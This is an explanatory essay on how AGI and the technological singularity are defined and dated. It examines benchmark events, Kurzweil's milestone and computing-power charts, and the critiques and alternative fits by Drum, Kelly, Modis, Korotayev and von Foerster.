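# Kurzweil's scale and the choice of benchmark events for judging when an AGI has been made

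## What a singularity, an AGI and a benchmark event are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities about as broad as a human's. People disagree about how broad and how strong those abilities must be, and about what kind of proof is needed. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly all mental work. A technological singularity is a predicted period of change so fast that life before it is no guide to life after it. Forecasters have predicted dates for all three since the 1960s. Each date needs a benchmark event, which is a specific event, such as passing a test, that people agree to count as the arrival.

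People have not yet agreed on a benchmark event for judging when an AGI has been made. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil charted milestones in the history of life and technology to show that change is accelerating, but he took his date for the singularity from projections of computing power. He also bet that a machine would pass for human in typed conversation. Other people have used forecasting questions, surveys of experts, a clause in a commercial contract, profiles of test scores and a set of puzzles. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be close, with its model GPT-6 Astra. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser compares that claim with older uses of the term. Does the answer to "has anyone made an AGI?" depend on the definition, and does it matter if it does?

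### Three events that often share a date

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defined three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also called superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers preferred to use "singularity" for the process in which machines that are better than people at designing machines build better machines, which then build even better ones.

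Treating these as one event does more harm the longer the time between them. Chalmers argued that AI would come "before long", AI+ "soon after" and AI++ soon after that, and he let "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. He thought years was a reasonable guess for the later steps, and noted that some people would say days for the last one. If the steps are that quick, one date is enough for all three, but if each takes thirty years, two forecasters who agree about the whole course of events can give dates sixty years apart because one is dating AI and the other AI++.

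To show that his own timescale of centuries was cautious, Chalmers listed four bolder forecasts: an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a singularity by 2021 and human-level AI by 2030. Each date is for a slightly different event. Kurzweil, who made the forecast for human-level AI, gives separate dates for different events. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting an AI that can do everything any human can by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

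Other writers use "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, defines both as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. Musser separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. A system can improve in one respect without improving in the other, so being "human-level" is not enough to make it an AGI.

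### The singularity from Good to Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that the machine could design still better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

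Nobody did, which is easy to judge because Good set such a high standard. The same standard would make a success hard to confirm, since he gave no procedure for checking every activity against every person. An operational definition specifies the procedure and the result that decide whether a term applies, and Good's definition did not do this.

The word "singularity" goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. Ulam recalled that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up the word in 1983 and narrowed its meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, but he himself considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Without them, he thought, there would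 only be a glut of technical riches.

Vinge named several routes to such minds: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. A singularity that came through biology would not need an AGI. He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years from now. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

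Kurzweil shifted the emphasis from the machine to the period around it. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes "a future period" in which technological change is so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. People merge with their technology, and afterwards there is no distinction between human and machine. Superior machines are part of his account, but the appearance of the first one is not yet the singularity as he defines it.

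Nor is his singularity one in the mathematical sense, which is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it runs off to infinity. Chalmers discusses a process that would deserve the name strictly. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on:

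2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If *t* is the number of years since the start, the speed at each doubling is 4/(4 − *t*) times the original speed, and this formula has no finite value at *t* = 4. Mathematicians call such growth hyperbolic. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop any real process short of infinity. Kurzweil relies on exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. He accepts that growth rates stay finite, though he writes that they become steep enough to look vertical. A date for his singularity therefore has to come from a threshold that somebody chose.

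The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools, which he called accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). He argued that their modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Someone who predicts the year 2099 by extending the trend in computer chips past the first smarter-than-human AI assumes, contrary to Good, that the new minds will not speed up the trend and, contrary to Vinge, that people can foresee what those minds will do. The schools also imply different benchmark events. A follower of Kurzweil can watch for a value on a smooth curve, but a follower of Vinge needs to look for the first mind smarter than any human, and a follower of Good for the moment when machines start to improve machines faster than people can.

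### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He used the term for machines that are at least as fast and as complex as the human brain, can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. The system did not have to be conscious, but it had to be able to replace people in jobs that ranged from running a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud mentions the singularity later in the paper, as a separate idea of Vinge's.

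Gubrud also doubted that AI would ever be exactly equivalent to a human. A machine with human intelligence would have instant access to databases, calculate quickly, never tire, and be copyable without a twenty-year education. He expected AI systems to take unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence. If he was right, a machine may never simply equal a person, because its strongest abilities will far exceed human level long before its weakest one reaches it.

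The paper had little influence on the name's later use. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI and needed a title. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that "Real AI" seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Peter Voss, another researcher in the circle, instead recalled on an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the name together. In a 2013 interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said the phrase lacked "pizazz" compared with a term like "Artificial Life".

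Kurzweil's term at the time was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because it implied that existing programs were "weak", which seemed the wrong word for a chess computer, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also saw a fault in the new name, AGI, because no real system will ever be totally general. "General" can therefore only mean general enough, and the book's title didn't specify how general that was.

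### Five choices inside a benchmark event

Anyone who proposes a benchmark event makes five choices, sometimes without noticing.

1. The thing to measure. Chalmers measured intelligence by behavior alone, so a machine with no inner life could qualify. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists economic measures, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. By those measures a brilliant machine that nobody uses is not an AGI.
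2. The threshold. Chalmers's "AI" has to match an average human. METR itself uses AGI for a system that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert's level, including complex projects that last for months. A machine could pass the one mark years before the other.
3. The test conditions. These include the time allowed, the tools, the number of attempts and the harness, which is the software around a model that feeds it a task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. Vinge saw in 1993 how much could turn on them. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, so the rules have to state whether such a team may sit it. He also allowed that weak hardware might support a human-equivalent mind that ran very slowly. Whether that mind passes depends on the clock.
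4. The judge. It may be the maker, a panel, a court or a crowd of forecasters. The maker knows the system best and often has the most to gain from the announcement. Bets and forecasting questions therefore come with resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling them, which leave the judge less room.
5. The date that counts. A laboratory may build a system in one month, demonstrate it in another and announce it later still, and outsiders may recognize what it was only after years of use. Vinge expected that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers, who would believe they were only adjusting some parameters. The term AGI has a history of this kind. Gubrud printed it in 1997, Legg proposed it afresh about five years later, and Goertzel's circle learned of the earlier use only some years after that.

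### Necessary, sufficient and merely suggestive signs

Two people can accept the same test and still draw different conclusions from the result, because they disagree about whether it is a necessary sign, a sufficient sign or merely evidence. Suppose a parent wants to know whether a child can swim. Staying afloat in deep water is a necessary sign, because a child who sinks cannot swim, but a child who floats may still be unable to get anywhere. Crossing the deep end alone is a sufficient sign, though a child who can swim may never have tried it. A certificate from last year's swimming course is merely evidence. It makes the ability more likely, but the teacher may have been generous. The test conditions also matter, since crossing with armbands does not show that a child can swim.

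Probabilities can express the same distinction. P(sign | AGI) is the chance of seeing the sign if the system is an AGI, and P(sign | no AGI) is the chance of seeing it if the system is not. A sign is necessary when P(sign | AGI) = 1, so its absence rules out AGI. It is sufficient when P(sign | no AGI) = 0, so its presence shows that the system is an AGI. It is evidence in favor whenever P(sign | AGI) is greater than P(sign | no AGI), and the larger the ratio of the first to the second, the stronger the evidence.

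Much of the disagreement about AGI is over whether an ability counts as a sufficient sign of intelligence, a necessary sign or only a piece of evidence. Chess once looked to many people like proof of intelligence. After computers won at it, Musser writes, the field redrew the boundary between human and machine, as it did after other advances. In effect, it stopped treating chess as a sufficient sign and began treating it as a piece of evidence. Kurzweil complained that skeptics have the opposite habit of claiming that whatever AI still does badly will always be beyond it, which in effect makes every human ability a necessary sign.

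The experts whom Musser interviewed disagree in the same way. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities, and he concludes that AGI arrived with the language models of a few years ago. Joscha Bach, another researcher, denies that today's systems qualify, because a truly intelligent one would not have to take in the entire internet to learn. Since Agüera y Arcas treats command of language as sufficient and Bach treats efficient learning as necessary, they could agree on every measurement of every model and still disagree about whether any of them is an AGI.

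In Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the Chinese commentator Hu Zhe concludes that AGI was never a fact to discover, only a standard that people must agree on and so far have not. That may be right about the word, but it doesn't make the choice of standard important. The importance depends on how far apart in time machines meet the serious definitions. A gap of a few months would hardly matter, except for a bet or contract that depended on the exact day, but if the gap were ten years, two honest judges using different definitions would disagree about the same machine for a decade.

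## Kurzweil's chart of milestones and the date it points to

Early in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil printed a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". It is a milestone scale, an ordered series of events that people use to estimate how far away the final event is. If taken literally, the chart's line puts the singularity at about the time Kurzweil drew it. He did not take his date of 2045 from this chart.

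### What the chart plots

Each point on the chart is an event in the history of life or technology. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic (a log-log plot), so each equal step multiplies the number of years by the same factor. The points run from the origin of life to the computer and lie close to a straight line.

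*Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a page on the book's website, lists the sources for the chart's dates, which cover the first complex cells, the Cambrian explosion, mammals, primates, apes, the genus *Homo*, speech, *Homo sapiens*, farming, writing, the wheel and computers. The page gives no rule for choosing these events over others.

Kurzweil printed several versions of the chart, one of which uses a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. In 2002 Modis published 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the Internet. The table gives some of them, with dates from *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). The last column shows each gap divided by the time left until 2000.

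| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 63% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
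| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Radio, cars, modern physics | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | | |

The gaps between milestones on Kurzweil's chart shrink from hundreds of millions of years to a few decades, but most of them take up about half of the time remaining until the date the chart points to.

### Why such a line has an end date

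Suppose that every gap is a fixed fraction *k* of the time left before some final date. If *T* years are left at one event, the next event comes after *kT* years, and *T*(1 − *k*) years are then left. After *n* events the time left is *T*(1 − *k*)ⁿ. This number never reaches zero, however large *n* becomes, so there is always room for another event. Yet all the gaps together add up to exactly *T*:

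*kT* + *kT*(1 − *k*) + *kT*(1 − *k*)² + … = *T*

Infinitely many events therefore fit before one finite date, like the doublings of computing speed in Chalmers's example. If *k* = 1/2 and we start 1,000 years before that date, the next event comes after 500 years, the second 250 years later, and the third 125 years after that. About one year is left after ten events, about eight hours after twenty, and half a minute after thirty.

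On a log-log plot this rule gives a straight line, because the logarithm of the gap equals the logarithm of the time left until the final date plus a constant. But the horizontal axis of Kurzweil's chart measures time before the present, which equals the time left only if the final date is the present. If the final date is later, the line has to bend near its recent end.

The bend is very hard to see. Suppose that the final date is 2045, the present is 2000 and *k* is again 1/2. An event 10,000 years before the present, such as the beginning of farming, is then followed by a gap of about 5,022 years, compared with 5,000 if the final date were 2000. Nobody can date the beginning of farming precisely enough to detect that difference. For an event 50 years before the present, the two gaps are 47.5 and 25 years. So only the last few events on the chart help to fix the date, and their importance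 is the hardest to judge.

### Drum's extension and Kurzweil's reply

The journalist Kevin Drum (2005), in a post for the *Washington Monthly*, agreed with Kurzweil that machines would become intelligent, but he noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to the month before he wrote, when major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart, and asked why the singularity was then still forty years away.

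Kurzweil replied by email that a log-log plot cannot validly be extended. He wrote that a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot run into the future, and that the plot served only to show that change had accelerated in the past. To extend a trend, he said, one should plot time on a linear axis and only the other quantity on a logarithmic one, and also check that nothing will stop the trend. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid".

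Kurzweil is right that the chart cannot extend into the future, since zero has no logarithm and the present lies infinitely far along the axis. But Drum stopped a month before the present, and the axis has room for the years from 1975 to 2005. If the pattern was real, it should have continued through those years, but it did not, unless one counts a major invention every week.

The method Kurzweil recommends doesn't make the chart a reliable forecast either. With time on an ordinary axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth makes a straight line. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, plotted Modis's milestones this way and found a steep curve. So the chart can illustrate past acceleration, as Kurzweil says, but it can't be used to predict a date.

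### The view from the year 1500

Kevin Kelly went further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He argued that the chart would have looked the same to almost anyone in the past. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have pointed to a singularity that same year.

A case of this is easy to construct from six events that happened 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years before 1500.

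| Years before 1500 | Date | Years to the next event |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98,500 BC | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 8500 BC | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | AD 500 | 900 |
| 100 | 1400 | 90 |
| 10 | 1490 | 9 |
| 1 | 1499 | |

Each gap is 90% of the time left before 1500, so the points form a perfectly straight line that ends in that year. A scholar in 1500 who knew what we know about prehistory could have filled the first five rows with burial of the dead, farming, the fall of Rome, the early Renaissance and Columbus's first voyage. The six events happened 100,500, 10,500, 1,500, 600, 510 and 501 years before 2000. When they are plotted from 2000, the line drops steeply at about 500 years before the present, and nobody would take 1500 for a singularity.

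Modis's real milestones behave in much the same way. The gaps that follow farming, writing, the Greeks and the fall of Rome take up 58%, 56%, 51% and 96% of the time left until 1500. These percentages are roughly as regular as those for the same list measured from 2000.

The weak point in Kelly's argument is that he treats the chart as exponential growth. An exponential curve looks the same everywhere, as Kurzweil agrees, and the place where it seems to turn vertical depends only on the scale of the drawing. A hyperbola has a fixed end date, so someone who fitted a true hyperbola in 1500 would get the same date as someone who fitted it today, though with a larger error. It therefore matters whether calculations made in different centuries give the same date.

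Kurzweil replied to Kelly that he was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see. He also argued that smooth growth can have sudden consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the doubling from 10 million to 20 million ten years later changed the world. He agreed that the singularity "is not a discrete event", which leaves the chart without a point that could serve as a benchmark event.

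Under a 2026 republication of Kelly's essay, a reader objected that a sudden change in how society is organized need not show up as a change in speed. Kelly accepted this and said such a change could come "any day now". Kelly's own objection is a reason to doubt dates taken from the curve, but not a reason to think that nothing dramatic will happen.

### Choosing and remembering the events

Modis built his list by collecting 302 events from 15 timelines, sorting them into periods that grow longer the further back they lie, and taking the peaks as his milestones. He openly acknowledges that only 12 of the timelines were independent, that he added the dates to one himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that one source was an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class. The sorting may matter more than these weaknesses, because if the periods lengthen by a constant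 factor, the peaks will tend to be spaced by a roughly constant factor too, which makes the line straight.

The dates are also uncertain. On the older list, *Homo sapiens* appears 555,000 years ago and people tame fire 325,000 years ago. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) reverses the order, with fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. These changes barely affect the line, because a factor of two is a small step on an axis that covers billions of years. The straight line is therefore robust, but a good fit is weak evidence that the list is right.

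A deeper problem is that the biological half of both lists follows a single branch of the tree of life. Mammals include primates, which include apes, which include the genus *Homo*, which includes *Homo sapiens*. Each group must be younger than the one that contains it, and we divide the groups more finely the closer they are to us. A list tracing the ancestry of one beetle species could crowd toward the present in the same way.

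The way people remember history may explain the rest of the pattern. Suppose that important events have always happened at the same rate, say one per decade, and that an event's chance of making the list is inversely proportional to its age. An event from 1,000 years ago then has a tenth of the chance of one from 100 years ago, so the listed events from that time are ten times as far apart. The gaps grow in proportion to the distance from the present, which produces the straight line without any acceleration. The line's end date is then the year in which the list is made.

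Modis raised this possibility himself in 2012. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. In 2025 he argued that the most important milestones are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting.

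People can also overrate new events. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) ends its list with a milestone that combines AI, big data and social media, so the list includes a version of the Facebook suggestion. None of this shows that change has not accelerated, and the last two centuries clearly brought more new technology than the two before them. But the chart cannot distinguish acceleration from the effects of how people choose and remember events, and its end date depends on that distinction.

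### Modis's S-curve

Modis never thought his milestones led to a singularity. In his view, natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to be the first part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again toward a ceiling. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains, so growth is fastest at the midpoint.

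To apply this to history, he needed a number for each milestone. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed all milestones are equally important, which makes the change each brings inversely proportional to the gap after it. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore counts as twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap.

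Modis fitted two curves to these numbers, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that gives the growth rate of a logistic. They fitted about equally well except at the last point, where the exponential was too high. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022. The logistic put the next three in 2033, 2078 and 2146. Modis (2024) reported in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, a write-up of a 2021 talk, that none of the exponential's five milestones had appeared. By the logistic fit, history had reached its midpoint in about 1990, and change should have been slowing since.

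Modis now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone on a par with the Internet. It came ten years earlier than his curve had predicted. He has refitted the curve to 14 milestones of human history, starting with fire, and concludes that change is peaking about now. He expects the next milestone to come around 2050 and bring less change than AI.

Kelly's objection to the singularity applies here too, because the peak has moved forward in time along with the author. On the newest list, the last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the latest is again the shortest. Modis's predicted slowdown depends on a gap that hasn't ended yet. If something as important as the Internet arrives in 2033, the amount of change assigned to AI will be almost three times the value on his curve.

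Charles Edward Culpepper complained in *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* (2015), published on a futurist blog, that Modis had not said enough about what limits technology. In biology, an S-curve levels off because food, water or space is limited. When the limit is unknown, the ceiling has to be estimated by fitting the curve to data, and these estimates can be very unstable. In Modis's own 2012 chapter, an S-curve fitted to world population since 1900 levels off in this century, while one fitted to the last 2,000 years levels off at 1.75 trillion people in about 2700.

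### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, who works on the mathematics of long-term history in Moscow, replaced each gap by its inverse. A gap of 100 years becomes a rate of one hundredth of a milestone per year. He then looked for the hyperbola that best fitted the rates on the Modis list as Kurzweil had used it, and found

*y* = 2.054/(2029 − *t*)

where *y* is the number of milestones per year and *t* is the calendar year. In 1829, with 200 years left, the formula gives about one milestone per century, and in AD 29 about one per thousand years. For the end of 2026 it gives about one per year. This is the rule from the derivation above in another form, with gaps of about half the time left and 2029 as the final date.

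Korotayev did the same with a list by the physicist Alexander Panov, who had counted "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the information age. Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work and shared no sources. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten events and Panov seven, and few of them match. Yet the hyperbola that best fits Panov's list has nearly the same constant, 1.886, and ends in 2027. Korotayev had doubted both lists, but this agreement made him take them seriously.

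The striking agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Each hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in its list, but on a scale of nine powers of ten, almost any list will fit about as well if each gap takes up between a third and nine tenths of the time left. Two people who forget the distant past at a similar rate would produce such lists independently.

The end dates also depend on the method. Panov had calculated a singularity for his own list by assuming that each period is shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he put at 2.67. He got 2004, almost the year in which he was writing. Korotayev mentions two further attempts. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko arrived at 1981, and in 1909, the historian Henry Adams arrived at 1921 by one calculation and 2025 by another. Except for Adams's second date, these all lie within about twenty years of when they were calculated, as one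 would expect from Kelly's argument.

Korotayev reads the 2029 date as a sign that the old trend must end at about that time, and he does not expect a singularity then. He thinks a long slowdown had already begun some decades earlier. His main reason is that the same kind of formula has been applied to world population, where the outcome is known.

### Von Foerster's Friday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". From 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years they derived a hyperbola. In Korotayev's rounded version the population in year *t* is

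*N* = 215 billion/(2027 − *t*)

The equation gives a population of 3.2 billion for 1960, 8 billion for 2000 and 107.5 billion for 2025. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe that the population would become infinite and used the equation to draw attention to the problem of population growth.

The formula was based on the idea that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can cooperate, so each person becomes more productive as the population grows, and growth speeds up. Growth at a fixed percentage per year is exponential, but if that percentage rises in proportion to the population, growth is hyperbolic.

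This case avoids most of the problems with milestones. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, but counting people doesn't require judging which ones are important. The predicted end date also stayed fairly stable regardless of when the forecast was made. Von Foerster's group reckoned that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Kelly's objection therefore has much less force here, but the forecast still failed.

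The population forecast took a while to fail, and Umpleby's list of the papers that followed in *Science* includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Korotayev dates the break in the trend to the early 1970s, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates the population's fall below the forecast to around 1993. Both can be right, since the population was above the original curve when its growth began to slow and took some years to drop below it. The birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960. The forecast's date passed three weeks ago. The United Nations expects the population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports.

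A close fit between a hyperbola and past data therefore shows only that the trend must break before the curve's end date. Korotayev expects the milestones to leave the hyperbolic trend, as population did, because he thinks population growth and technological progress drive each other. More people have more ideas, and new technology feeds more people. By his figures, the population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, and the gaps between the revolutions shrank by about the same factor. If that is the mechanism, slower population growth should also end the acceleration of technology.

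The conclusion holds only as long as research needs people. In *1960*, a blog post about von Foerster's equation, Alexander (2019) accepts that falling population growth "cancelled" the singularity but adds that AI might bring it back. If machines can do research, money can buy more researchers without more births, and the feedback loop between ideas and the number of minds could start again.

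## Kurzweil's computing scale and the years 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil took his date for the singularity from a different chart in *The Singularity Is Near*, which shows how many calculations per second $1,000 will buy in each year. It has the layout he recommended to Drum, in which only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Marks on that axis show the computing power of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains together. When the curve crosses a mark, $1,000 should buy that much computing power.

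Prices are easier to measure than the importance of the wheel or the printing press, so this scale avoids most of the problems with the milestones. It still depends on judgements about how much computing a brain does and how much amounts to a singularity.

### From an insect brain to all human brains

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, Kurzweil gives two estimates of the computing speed needed to reproduce a human brain. Simulating every connection would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second (10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal). He thinks 10¹⁶ is enough to imitate what each region of the brain does, and he uses this lower figure to set his dates. At 10¹⁶ each, ten billion human brains total 10²⁶ calculations per second.

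Other estimates differ a good deal. The blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 signals per second to get slightly more than 10¹⁶, but its author suspects that even Kurzweil would call this method "tendentious". In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) put the brain at 10¹⁴, assuming that an efficient program can imitate a group of a thousand neurons without simulating each one. Kurzweil's higher figure is 100,000 times as large as Moravec's.

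For the price of computing, Kurzweil fitted a formula to the machines of the twentieth century:

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4ˣ − 11

*S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and *x* is the number of centuries since 1900. In ordinary exponential growth, the logarithm of *S* would rise by the same amount every year. In this formula the logarithm grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil estimated the doubling time at three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle and one year by 2005. He reasoned that people use computers to design better computers, which makes growth exponential, and that growing budgets for computing then raise the rate of growth. He also considered equations that reach infinity at a finite date, but rejected them because matter and energy are finite.

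| Mark | Calculations per second | Year in which $1,000 buys them |
|---|---|---|
| Insect brain | 10¹⁰ | 2002 |
| Mouse brain | 7 × 10¹² | 2013 |
| One human brain | 10¹⁶ | 2023 |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ | 2049 |

The last two rows are Kurzweil's own. The first two come from scaling his human figure down by the number of neurons, about 100,000 for an insect and 70 million for a mouse, and putting the results into his formula.

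The blog post *Singularity missed* (2024) judged the chart to be at least 23 years off because of the insect mark. That judgment is wrong if the mark means 10¹⁰ calculations per second, which any new laptop can exceed. It is fairer if the mark means that a $1,000 machine can find food, avoid a hand and land on a leaf. The post's main objection is that people rarely ask whether brains belong on a chart of computers.

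### The calculation behind 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. In outline:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. By 2030 the world will spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That is a billion (10⁹) purchases of $1,000.
3. The computers made each year will therefore perform 10¹⁷ × 10⁹ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all living human brains.
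4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. At the same spending, a year's new computers will perform 10²⁶ × 10⁹ = 10³⁵.
5. This is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil puts the singularity there.

Kurzweil declined to call the early 2030s a singularity because the machines would not yet have expanded our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts could not see why matching all human brains every year would not transform society when a billionfold increase would. This is harder to explain because Kurzweil expected machines to run at peak capacity all the time and to share skills and memories, so 10²⁶ calculations per second in machines should achieve more than the same number in people.

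The number one billion has no special meaning either. It is the yearly spending divided by $1,000, and Kurzweil seems to have chosen $1,000 because it is a round number close to the price of a personal computer. If he had drawn the chart for $1 and kept the same top mark, the singularity would have required a trillion times the capacity of humanity. AI Impacts suggests that a factor of one billion might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened. That seems right, but an upper bound is a poor benchmark event because the disruption could come decades earlier.

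The threshold is therefore a judgement about impact, which people can make without counting calculations. In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always twenty years away. A month later, Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity* that leaders in Silicon Valley were saying AI was already driving change faster than people could keep up with. Quiggin's comparison doesn't quite fit Kurzweil, whose date has stayed at 2045, which was forty years away in 2005 and is nineteen years away now.

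AI Impacts points out that the calculation compares the computers made in one year with all the brains alive, when it should count all the computers in use. If computers last four years, correcting this might make the date a year or two earlier. A larger problem is that Kurzweil's main text and appendix give different dates. In the text, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, but the formula in the appendix reaches those values in about 2026 and 2049. The rise by nine powers of ten therefore takes about 13 years in the text and 23 in the appendix. A timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* gives a third version, in which $1,000 buys a thousand human brains, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second, by 2030.

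### How far the date moves

Changing an input by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, moves the date by about ten times the doubling time. In Kurzweil's formula, computing power doubles about every eight months in the 2040s. If a human brain needs 10¹⁹ calculations per second, Kurzweil's higher estimate, the billionfold mark moves from 2049 to 2055. If it needs only 10¹³, the mark moves to 2042. With Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, the mark falls in 2044, which is closer to 2045 than Kurzweil's 2049 is.

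Changing the billionfold has exactly the same effect, because only the product of the two numbers matters. A millionfold would be enough in 2042, and a trillionfold would take until 2055. If both numbers are too low by a factor of 1,000, the date is 2061, and if both are too high by that factor, it is 2034. Such large errors change the date so little that Kurzweil could fairly say his estimate of the brain, which critics attack, hardly matters. Whether to require a billionfold at all matters most. If matching humanity were enough, the formula would put the singularity in 2026.

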